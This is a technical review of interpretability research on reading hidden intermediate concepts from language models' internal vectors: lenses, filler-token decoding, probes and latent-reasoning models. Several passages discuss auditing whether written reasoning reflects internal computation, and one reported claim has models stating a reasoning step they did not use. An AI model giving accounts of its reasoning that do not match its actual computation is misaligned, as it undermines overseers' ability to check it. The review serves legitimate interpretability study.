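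They fix this by adding the missing entity by hand. They split a phrase such as "The Great Barrier Reef" into tokens, convert these into vectors, multiply by a chosen strength (4 in their example), and add the result to the output of one attention head in layer 9 as the model runs. The method is related to the logit lens because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Adding a token's input vector therefore pushes the residual stream roughly along the logit lens's direction for that token.

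*Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) concludes from this work that failing to recall the intermediate entity is a key reason models do worse on multi-hop prompts, and that injecting it is an efficient way to improve their performance. The injected entity may help by supplying the missing reasoning step, but adding the name of a reef could also raise the probability of "Australia" because the two often appear together.

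The diagnosis also doesn't apply well to the larger models in other studies. Biran and colleagues could often read the bridge even when their models answered incorrectly, so it wasn't missing in many of those cases. Yu and colleagues found that most of LLaMA 2 7B's errors on possessive questions occurred because the model favored the bridge over the answer. If a model already answers "Maria" instead of "Leopold", injecting more of "Maria" would probably make its answers worse.

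## Reading hidden steps without an answer key and checking written reasoning

The experiments so far all began with a known bridge. A researcher who doesn't know the bridge can't look up its rank, compare it with a decoy or plan a swap, and has only a ranked list of words to interpret.

Brauer and colleagues print part of one such list, taken from a model that was adding two numbers. From the top, its entries are the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese expression for "number five", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". The problem was evidently to add the atomic numbers of neptunium (93) and boron (5). A reader who didn't know this could use the list to support an interpretation about planets, California or nuclear fuel. Even a chemist could misread it, since californium is element 98, the sum of the two numbers, and uranium is next to neptunium in the periodic table.

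When the bridge concept isn't known in advance, the reader chooses a word after seeing the readout rather than before, and a list of 50 words nearly always contains one that fits a plausible story. To measure how often such interpretations are right, researchers can use questions whose hidden steps they know and withhold those steps from whoever reads the list. Brauer and colleagues did this with models that compute over filler tokens.

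### Computation over filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", placed between a question and its answer. The model still computes a vector at each one, which gives it more positions to work in. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion), on four families of tasks. The last two columns give accuracy without and with filler.

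| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 81 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

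Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited when it produced the filler itself.

In two-fact addition, the logit lens showed the first number early in the filler, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. On the systems of equations, the hidden values appeared in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value became readable right before the model wrote it.

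### Decoding the filler step by step

The heatmaps behind these observations require knowing the hidden values in advance. The decoding pipeline doesn't:

1. Run the model and save the vector at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the vectors from layers 30 to 60, the second half of the model. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all examples at the same layer and position, to remove tokens that always rank high. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position.
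3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals. A value that is weakly readable in many places can therefore still make the list.
4. Give the list, with its scores, to another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6) and ask what the first model was thinking about. This judge doesn't see the question or the answer. It returns its best guess and up to ten alternatives.

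The pipeline needs no training or labels, but the judge's instructions contain hints about the task. For two-fact addition, they mention a calculation and ask for two numbers. An auditor examining an unfamiliar task wouldn't know to include these hints.

Subtracting the average can help or hurt. In two-fact addition with dots as the filler, it raised the share of cases where Sonnet named both numbers from 74% to 82%. With counting as the filler, it lowered the share where Haiku had both among its top ten guesses from 91% to 79%. The drop occurred because the numbers in the filler score high in every example, so the subtraction suppresses them even when one is the hidden value.

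The next table gives the share of correctly answered questions where the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
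| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

These are the sources of the paper's headline figures, 82–94% with the better judge and 35–85% without a judge. The figures without a judge count only numbers in the numeric tasks and only words in the letter task, so they depend on the auditor knowing which kind of value to look for.

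When only one value is hidden, two candidates also allow one wrong guess. In one-fact addition, the right number came first in 63% of cases without a judge, and Sonnet's first guess was right in 84%. In the systems of equations, the hidden variable came first in 55%. In most of the other cases, the top number was the next value in the same calculation, such as 3da instead of da. The list is therefore good at identifying the numbers in a calculation but not at showing how each one is used, so an auditor couldn't reconstruct the equations from it.

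The choice of lens made little difference on two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3. For each of the three numbers, a Jacobian lens and the logit lens succeeded most often at the same layer and position, with success rates within two percentage points of each other.

### How much of the reading comes from the judge

A capable judge could score well by guessing typical answers. To test this, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question of the same kind. The share of right answers among its top two guesses fell to 3.4% or less in every test, so the judge needs the right list.

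It could still be doing part of the work itself. The question in two-fact addition names both elements, so "tungsten" in the list may be no more than a trace of the question. A judge that sees "tungsten" can supply 74 from its own knowledge of chemistry, even if the first model never looked it up. Two further controls with Sonnet bear on this:

| What the judge saw | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
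| The full list | 82% | 90% |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36% | 73% |
| The full list, with the two right numbers replaced by random ones | 39% | 28% |

When the right numbers were missing from the list, the judge's success fell by more than half. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge only selects candidates from the list. This is true of many cases, but the judge still named both numbers in 39% of the DeepSeek cases, so it must have worked them out from the remaining words. That is slightly more often than the two numbers appear at the top of the list without any judge. The random replacements may also have misled the judge, in which case it can work out the numbers on its own more than 39% of the time.

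The letter task has the same weakness, and the researchers didn't run these two controls on it. If "Haryana" is in the list, a judge that knows Indian geography can answer "Chandigarh". The systems of equations are the best evidence for the pipeline because outside knowledge doesn't help the judge there. The judge added almost nothing, and the hidden value was still among the top two numbers in 82% of cases.

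### Moving the filler from one question to another

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it computes over the filler by copying parts of the KV cache, the stored keys and values through which later tokens attend to earlier ones, from one question to another. The two questions had the same second number but different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the first question's cache into the run on the second at the filler positions only. Over 500 pairs with 100 filler dots, the rank of the first question's answer improved from 96 to 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

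The systems of equations gave a similar result. The rank of the other question's answer improved from 236 to 15, and the transplant changed the model's output in 35% of cases, but only 6% of outputs were the other question's answer. So most of the changes disrupted the calculation without redirecting it. The success rates are far below the 70% for bridge swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the model can still read the original question in the prompt.

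A more precise version tested whether the lens picks out the right positions. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, the first number was often readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only these 12 improved the rank of the other question's answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 improved it by 12 places and never changed the output to that answer. The positions where the lens reads a number are therefore the ones that influence the answer most. But like any activation patch, a transplant can't show that the model uses the number in the form the lens reads.

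### What wrong answers leave behind

The pipeline can also help explain errors. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact addition wrong, both numbers being added were among the top two in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it was right. For Kimi K2, the figures were 82% and 72%. The correct sum was among the top two numbers more often when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, at 22% versus 2% for DeepSeek V3 and 11% versus 0.7% for Kimi K2.

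Brauer and colleagues infer that the models usually retrieve both facts but fail to add them. Finding both numbers is good evidence that the models retrieved the facts. The missing sum is less informative, because a model that had formed the right sum would usually have given it as its answer. The researchers explain the higher recovery rate by the absence of the sum, which leaves less competition for the top two places. The higher rate does not mean that the models represent the two numbers more strongly when they fail.

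For questions about capitals, by contrast, the capital was readable less often when the answer was wrong than when it was right (48% against 58% in DeepSeek V3, and 42% against 58% in Kimi K2), so the models probably hadn't retrieved it in some of the cases they got wrong.

This kind of diagnosis works because the tasks break into clear steps, and each task has a hidden value that is a number, an element or a city. The researchers chose the tasks for that reason, and they limit their claims to such tasks and to models that aren't trying to hide anything. No single token stands for a plan or an intention to deceive, so a judge would have to infer it from related words, and a plausible but wrong explanation is hardest to catch when it rests on that kind of inference.

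### Comparing the written bridge with the internal one

When a model writes out its reasoning, the auditor has a bridge to look for, but the model may have used a different one. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the written bridge with the one used in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models questions from TwoHopFact and told them to name the bridge before answering.

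Hong and colleagues mainly use a linear probe trained on one-hop questions. For "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is", the probe learns to predict "Justin", the first token of the answer, from the vector at the end of the subject's name. They applied it to two-hop questions such as "The mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber is named". They probed the end of the subject's name both in the question and where the name recurs in the model's first written step, before the model writes the bridge. They counted the bridge as detected if the probe found it at either place.

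| Model | Correct bridge written and detected | Correct bridge detected but not written | Written bridge not detected | Neither, or the same wrong bridge in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 18% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 0.1% | 43% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% | 0% | 54% | 29% |

The written and internal bridges therefore agree in 46% to 57% of cases, if the last column counts as agreement. The paper's own score takes the probe's result as the truth and averages two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for cases where the probe detects the correct bridge and one for cases where it doesn't. The three models score 0.45 to 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

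In one case, the probe detected a bridge that Llama did not write. The question was where the developer of the game *Plane Crazy* is listed. Llama wrote that the developer was PopCap Games, while the probe detected the correct developer, InnerWorkings.

The most common mismatch is a written bridge that the probe doesn't detect. The data don't establish Hong and colleagues' interpretation that the model reached its answer by a shortcut and only claimed to have used the bridge. The models answered only 20% to 33% of the questions correctly, so at least a third of these cases must have a wrong final answer, which a shortcut to the right answer can't explain. The model also must have represented the bridge to write it. It may have retrieved "Justin" at the word "is", one token after the position that was probed. Changing the written bridge and checking whether the answer changes to match would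 be a more direct test.

### False matches when any layer counts

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tuned lens. They counted the bridge as present if its first token was among the top 100 at any layer, at either of the two positions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so this test covers 64 lists of 100 tokens. If the lists were independent random draws from the whole vocabulary, an unrelated token would appear in at least one of them about 5% of the time. The chance would rise to about 73% if the lists were drawn only from 5,000 tokens that begin names, including the unrelated token.

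They don't report how often an unrelated bridge passes this test, but their other figures limit how much this could affect the results. In Qwen3, the lens and the probe agreed on 92% of questions, so the lens found a bridge that the probe missed in at most 8% of them. That could still be up to about 40% of the lens's hits, because the probe found the correct bridge in only 11% of questions. The 92% agreement is also only slightly higher than the 89% that a lens would get by never finding a bridge.

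Besides producing false matches, a reading can miss the bridge, because a tuned lens tends to show the answer instead. The choice of tool also affects the result. Qwen3's agreement score was 0.51 with the probe and 0.39 with the lens.

### What training for agreement changed

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their written reasoning match the probe. On two-hop questions, the best method was to sample 16 responses per question, keep those where the written and internal bridges agreed, and fine-tune the model on them. The agreement score rose from 0.47 to 0.59 in Llama, from 0.51 to 0.71 in Qwen3 and from 0.45 to 0.69 in Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed in Qwen3 and Gemma, and rose from 20% to 27% in Llama. The agreement scores also rose when measured with the tuned lens, which was not used in training.

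Training seems to have changed what the models write more than how they compute. When the researchers replaced the bridge's internal vector with one from another question, the output changed in 61% of cases before training and 65% after. By contrast, training on written multiplication did change the computation. In the cases that improved after training, altering an intermediate product in the written work changed the result 29% of the time before training and 72% after.

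Better agreement doesn't necessarily make the written reasoning more useful. In Qwen3, the largest shift was from the group where the probe had missed the written bridge to the group in the table's last column. Some of these responses may have replaced a correct bridge with a wrong one that the probe also detected, which would still raise the score. If the probe was wrong, the training taught the model to repeat the probe's errors.

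### Models that reason in vectors

Some models reason without writing intermediate text. At each step, they feed the last layer's vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. One training method, CODI, teaches a model to reason in text and in vectors at the same time, and to reach similar internal states either way. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B that reasons in six vector steps.

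They gave the model word problems with two intermediate values. For example, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The model has to compute 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probability at these vectors, even when the final answer was wrong. Most other tokens in the readouts were hard to interpret.

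Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems lowered accuracy only if those problems had a different intermediate value. Replacing the fifth could also change the answer to the value that the replacement implied, though not very often. The model could partly solve the problems from the prompt alone. When Cywinski and colleagues removed the specific numbers from the prompt's vectors, accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the reasoning vectors brought it back to about 20%.

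A series of forum posts applied a tuned lens to the same model, with less clear results. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* reports that the final answer is most readable at vectors 2 and 4 (probably the third and fifth, counting from zero), whereas Cywinski and colleagues found that these vectors don't contain it. *Latent reasoning sprint 1* gives 10 as the answer to the team problem, but the correct answer is 24, so the matches it reports may be with a wrong answer. *Latent reasoning sprint 3* adds that the lens sometimes finds only a number close to the answer, at no consistent layer or vector. A tuned lens fitted on CODI's reasoning vectors also failed on the model's ordinary vectors.

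Fixed templates may make the readings look more orderly than they are in general. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on chains in which each value depends on the previous one. CODI formed readable intermediate values on short chains, but only the later ones on long chains.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared CODI with control models. One control that doesn't feed its vectors back in matched the expected intermediate values more often than CODI did. A model trained only on written reasoning showed the same alternation between steps as CODI. In all the models, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely on longer problems. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that CODI's training taught the model to use its vectors as a scratchpad, though the lens may well have found real intermediate values in CODI.

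A simpler check is to remove the vectors. In the same study, this lowered CODI's accuracy on arithmetic from 42% to 26% but left it at 80% on a task that involves following links in a graph. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) found the same difference between tasks with CODI and a related method called Coconut. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without any reasoning vectors, so even a convincing readout from those vectors would not have explained the answer.

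### Testing a reading by changing the question

On arithmetic, where the vectors do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions rather than single values. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They took the top ten tokens at each vector and worked backwards from 70, checking that 30 and 40 appeared earlier. They then did the same for the numbers that produce 30 and 40. They found a complete solution in up to 65–93% of correctly answered problems. Some of these matches could be accidental, since the lists contain many small round numbers and a typical problem has about five acceptable solutions.

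They also developed a method that doesn't need the expected solution. It proposes a calculation that could explain a number in the readout, then changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the readout changes accordingly. If the 30 comes from 10 × 3, for example, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should turn it into 40. A number that appears by chance, or because it is common in such problems, would fail this test. The method found a verified solution for most of the correctly answered problems but only a minority of the wrong ones.

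The same idea could help with the filler lists. Replacing boron with carbon in the question should change 5 to 6 and leave 93 unchanged, while an unrelated word should not change predictably. But the element's name would change too, even if the model had never looked up its atomic number, so the auditor has to test the number itself.

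## How recovery varies across models and kinds of concept

Most studies of bridge recovery test a single model, or change the questions, the lens and the score along with the model, so their recovery rates don't show which models are easier to read. Ni and Zou, by contrast, applied one score to four open models. After the models had given in to their peers, the bridge was far more readable in Qwen3.5-4B than in Qwen3.6-27B, so a larger model isn't necessarily easier to read. But this comparison applies only to that situation, because Qwen3.6-27B scored much higher when it answered alone.

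In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept tended to appear at the top of a readout more often in the larger models, but the test may partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

### Outside tests on Qwen and Gemma

*JLence*, a code repository, repeats several of the Claude experiments on two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion). Its documentation lists five of the six main findings as reproduced. The evidence on reading bridge concepts comes from a single prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is.

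The documentation gives the rank of the answer, Paris, for all four models. In those four models, the Jacobian lens placed Paris in the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier than the logit lens did. The documentation gives the rank of the bridge, France, for only two models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, France ranked first at layer 6, and Paris was near the top from layer 7. In Gemma 2 9B, Paris ranked first by layer 25, and France ranked between second and fourth from layer 25 to layer 40.

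Paris outranks France in the Gemma readout, so the result doesn't show that the model found the country first, although the documentation presents it as a two-hop chain becoming visible. The prompt is also a poor test because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can go straight from the tower to the city. The readouts also included Rome, Venice and Italy, so some hits may reflect a general association with European places.

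The spider prompt in *J-Space* is a cleaner example, though also only one prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 it showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws" instead. A test that accepts only "spider" could miss layers where the concept is readable as "spiders".

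*JLence* also replaced France with China in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. In both Qwen models and Gemma 2 9B, the answers changed to China's. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should have stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B still answered Berlin and gave Beijing a probability of about 0.5%. In Gemma 2 9B, the probability of Beijing rose to 72%, higher than the 42% it reached on the France question. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of Berlin fell from 48% to 0.8%.

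The swap formula shows how this can happen. If the lens direction for France overlaps with something all European countries share, a vector about Germany also has a sizeable "France" coordinate, and the swap replaces it with "China". In two of the three models, a successful swap therefore doesn't show that the model was using France in particular. Bridge swaps need the same control, so a researcher who swaps France for China should also apply the swap to a question whose bridge is Germany and check that the answer doesn't change.

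*JLence* could not reproduce the finding that lens directions matter for some tasks and not for others. Swapping Spanish for French left Claude's continuation of a Spanish passage in Spanish, but the same swap changed the continuation to French in the Qwen and Gemma models. Removing 40 lens-derived directions from Gemma 2 9B lowered performance on multi-step questions by 36%, but removing random directions lowered it by 32%.

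The documentation attributes these failures to the models' size, which may be right, but the method also differed. Gurnee and colleagues removed whichever directions were most active at each position, while the Gemma test removed one fixed set everywhere. On the Qwen models, however, the author chose active directions for each input, and multi-step reasoning still didn't collapse.

### What the GPT-2 test scored

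The failed replication on GPT-2 used 60 prompts to compare how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own most likely next token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, with the two practically tied at the remaining layer. The replication did not test whether the Jacobian lens finds bridge concepts, so it is not direct evidence against the Claude results.

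A bridge concept is usually a poor next token, so a lens can find bridges even if its top word seldom matches the model's next-token prediction, as the Jacobian lens does in Sonnet 4.5. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, however, *JLence* found that the Jacobian lens's top word matched the prediction more often than the logit lens's did, 11% of the time against 3%.

A second GPT-2 test measured how well each lens predicted the next few tokens of the text, up to five positions ahead. This is fairer to the Jacobian lens, which is supposed to capture later outputs, but it again did worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 small, it gave these tokens log probabilities 8 to 9 lower, which makes them at least 3,000 times less probable. This is decent evidence that this version of the lens works poorly on GPT-2, though the test did not directly measure how well it recovers concepts that never appear in the text.

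The same replication found that **common tokens have an advantage**. In GPT-2, the last step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the prompt. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Subtracting it changed the ranks at the earliest layer a great deal:

| Lens | Rank of the predicted token | Rank after subtracting the fixed amount |
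|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give an average rank of about 25,000. Without the help of token frequency, the Jacobian lens did worse than chance at this layer. It also still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain the difference between them.

Another variant kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the lens's matrix and appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. This was because its top tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, which are often reasonable predictions. It had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts.

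An advantage for common tokens could also distort comparisons between kinds of concept. If "Paris" starts with a higher score than "Chandigarh", Western capitals will look easier to recover even if the model represents both cities equally well. The effect may be smaller in the many newer models whose normalisation adds no fixed amount. Decoys that match the bridge in category and frequency would control for this advantage.

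### Separating model differences from fitting errors

An apparent difference between two models may come from how researchers fitted the lens. The two code checks in the GPT-2 replication don't rule this out. In the first, replacing the Jacobian with the identity gave exactly the logit lens, but this check would pass however wrong the fitted matrix was, because it replaces that matrix. In the second, the derivatives matched numerical estimates almost perfectly, but they would also match if the code took its vectors from the wrong layer, as long as it differentiated them correctly.

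Comparing the result with a published lens can reveal such mistakes, but the comparison needs care. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* found a cosine similarity of 0.51 between the lens directions of a trained model and those of a randomly initialised one. They look alike because the residual stream carries a vector forward even if the layers do nothing useful, so every Jacobian contains the identity:

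J = I + (J − I)

Only the second part reflects what the layers compute. Comparing that part alone lowered the similarity to 0.008.

The author also fitted the Olmo lens on two separate samples of 25 documents. The two fitted lenses had a similarity of 0.987, which indicates how much variation to expect from the choice of text. In a different model, mistakenly using a neighbouring layer, as described earlier, gave a similarity of 0.96. Without a measurement like the 0.987, readers could easily dismiss such a gap as noise.

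*JLence* measures effects at the last layer and includes every token position, whereas the reference code stops one layer earlier and leaves out the first few positions and the last one. It also estimates some readouts by nudging the vector and measuring the change. The right size of nudge depends on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, the default produced an error of 7%, and a nudge ten times larger reduced it to 0.5%. Using one setting for all four models would have made the largest model look less readable only because of numerical error.

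The published Olmo files don't show how readable the model's bridge concepts are. They include readouts for five prompts but no recovery score. They have full lens matrices only for the finished model, and for 24 stages of training they have only 32 random directions at one layer. This is enough to track how the lens changes during training, but not to tell when a bridge concept becomes readable.

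### Models trained from scratch

Small models trained on invented facts avoid many of these difficulties, because researchers know exactly which facts and questions the model has seen. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity and relation had its own token, which ruled out effects from long names and word associations.

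The training data included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop questions, all built from 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts. Zhang and colleagues then used new two-hop questions to compare the standard model with a looped one, whose upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
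| Used in training chains | Used in training chains | About 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in training chains | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in training chains | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 84% |

They used the logit lens to track the bridge at the first relation, where the model can first identify it, and the answer at the second relation. In the fully trained model, the bridge was clear by layer 5 and the answer became more probable from layer 6. Early in training, when the model had only memorised its training questions, the answer was readable but the bridge was not yet clear. By 100,000 training steps, the pattern matched the fully trained model's.

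Memorisation can therefore produce early answers like those *Layer-Order Inversion* reported in GPT-J and Llama 3, but this doesn't show that it caused them. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on the exact questions, while a pretrained model may only have been trained on related text.

To see what changed as the model learned to generalise, the researchers replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the model answer wrongly. The model began to answer correctly despite the replacement at about the time it began to answer new questions. It seems the model must represent an entity in much the same way, whichever fact leads to it, before later layers can use it in new combinations. A lens might find the right word well before then.

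The failures on the second fact have a different cause. Blocking the path from the first relation to the second in layers 6 to 8 made the model fail almost all two-hop questions, but a similar block in those layers barely affected single facts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the model has seen a fact only on its own, the upper layers don't learn to look it up because the lower layers already do. The model should then form the bridge well and still answer wrong when a question's second fact is one of these, similar to what Biran and colleagues saw in larger models.

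The looped model largely solves this problem because the same weights look up facts in both halves. It also worked on sentences built from Wikidata, where it answered 66% of the hardest type of question correctly. But the training data were unusual in both cases. In the synthetic experiment, the model was trained on about seven two-hop questions for every fact used in them, and ordinary text is unlikely to have a similar ratio. Pretrained models may not go through the same stages.

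### Countries, months, animals and number words

Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 trials in which they swapped concepts that the prompt names, such as France. The trials covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four concepts and four question templates per category. Overall, 40% of the swaps succeeded at normal strength and 53% at double strength.

Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Before the swap, countries were also the most strongly present along their lens directions, and number words were the least. But 91 swaps still failed at double strength, and with only four concepts per category, other differences between the categories could also matter.

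The 40% figure probably underestimates how often swaps succeed on bridge concepts. These prompts name the concept, so the model can recall the fact directly from the word "France". Gurnee and colleagues include this kind of one-step recall among the tasks that don't depend on lens directions. On two-hop questions, where only the model's own vectors can supply the bridge, the same kind of swap succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

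One proposed explanation for why the number words are hard to recover is that the model may work with small numbers without using the readable concepts at all. Another is that it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens "three" or "four". Lenses did recover other numbers, including intermediate results such as 21 and 42 in Claude and many hidden numbers in DeepSeek V3. In Claude's arithmetic problem, the multiplier 2 appeared as "doubled", so a search for "three" should also include "3", "third" and "triple".

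A direction built without the lens could help decide between the two explanations. A researcher could average the model's vectors over many contexts that involve three of something, subtract the average for other numbers, and swap along the resulting direction. If the swap changes the answer, the researcher could then split the direction into its lens part and the rest, as Gurnee and colleagues did for China. If the effect came mainly from the lens part, the concept was readable under other words.

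### Long names and concepts without a word

Some swaps probably fail because the lens is restricted to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues expect that a concept can seem weakly present because the model's representation of it doesn't match any one token's direction. This happened in the Tchaikovsky example, where swapping the long name worked only with a direction for the whole name.

The template lens suits such names when the researcher already knows the bridge. Patchscopes is more useful for discovering an unknown bridge because it needs no list of candidates.

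Abstract concepts are harder to recover because their content may be spread over many tokens. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a way to look for them. They recorded the model's vector just before it answered a request to describe a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and approximated the result with a combination of 16 lens directions. This combination accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when the model had to choose something from a category and name it, swapping one concept for another along this combination brought the substitute into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the swap used the rest of the vector.

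The same procedure could produce a set of words that together identify a concept with no name of its own. A researcher would then look in a readout for the whole set rather than a single word. The 59% figure doesn't predict how often this would succeed, because it comes from concepts the model was about to name.

A readout can contain all the right words without showing how they relate. This hardly matters for the spider question, since "spider" can only be the animal and "eight" the number. But in the question about Mozart's mother's spouse, the bridge and the answer are both people, and a list containing "Maria" and "Leopold" doesn't show which one the model treats as the mother and which as her spouse. Recovering the bridge therefore depends more on interventions when the bridge and the answer belong to the same category.

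### Which language the bridge appears in

The bridge may also appear in a different language from the question. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The word "Chinese" also appeared, perhaps as a record of which language to answer in. This fits earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, who decoded content close to English from the intermediate layers of models reading other languages.

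English words at the top of a readout don't by themselves show that the model relies on English, because a token's score depends on the length of its direction as well as on how closely the vector points along it. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction for an English word, which has length 2, and 0.15 with the direction for its Chinese translation, which has length 1. The scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so the English word ranks higher even though the vector points more towards the Chinese one. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity removes the effect of length.

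The swap experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"), which an artefact of the ranking could not cause. The direction for "long" may still contain some of the direction for 长, which is especially plausible for translations. The timing comparison that Gurnee and colleagues used for two-hop questions could test this.

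Bridge concepts sometimes appear in a language other than English. *JLence* found the Chinese word for Paris in late layers on its English prompt, and DeepSeek V3's readouts contained the Chinese word for boron. A score that accepts only words in the question's language will miss such hits. Accepting translations gives the bridge more chances to match, so its decoys need the same number of translations.

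### Heads that carry the bridge in five languages

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same attention heads to answer a two-hop question in different languages. They translated the relations in 82,020 Wikidata questions into Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish but kept the subject's name in English. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B only on questions where the model could recall both facts in the question's language and failed when part of the prompt was missing.

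A head that carries the bridge should matter when the model has to infer the bridge and matter less when the question names it. The researchers estimated each head's importance *I* from how strongly a small change to its output would affect the error, and combined three measurements:

score = z(*I* on the first hop) + z(*I* on the two-hop question) − z(*I* on the second hop)

The function z puts the three on a common scale. Heads that scored high in all five languages formed a general group, and each language other than English had its own group. The researchers then kept only the heads whose removal made the right answer less likely, which left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model.

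Removing the general heads divided the probability of the right answer by about two to eight, depending on the model and language. It changed the log probability 39 to 89 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers did. This shows that the heads matter, but the ratio overstates how special they are, because the researchers selected them partly for having this effect. Heads chosen for their importance to one-hop questions would be a better comparison.

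The languages have more in common, even outside the general group, than Kim and colleagues suggest when they describe the language-specific groups as almost completely separate. The overlap is small in absolute terms, but so are the groups. In Qwen, the published overlap corresponds to 11 heads shared by the Korean group of 87 and the Chinese group of 38. Two random groups of those sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

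The evidence that the language-specific heads carry the bridge is weaker. The researchers inserted the vector of a head's whole layer into a Patchscopes prompt and accepted the head if any of several attempts named the bridge. In one accepted case, a question about the developer of Windows Update produced rambling text about Samsung and Windows that eventually mentioned Microsoft. Requiring at least three successes reduced the number of Llama heads from 8 to 1 for Korean, 11 to 0 for Chinese, 31 to 13 for Japanese and 9 to 0 for Spanish. Qwen's counts fell, in the same order, from 87 to 49, 38 to 8, 28 to 4 and 31 to 10.

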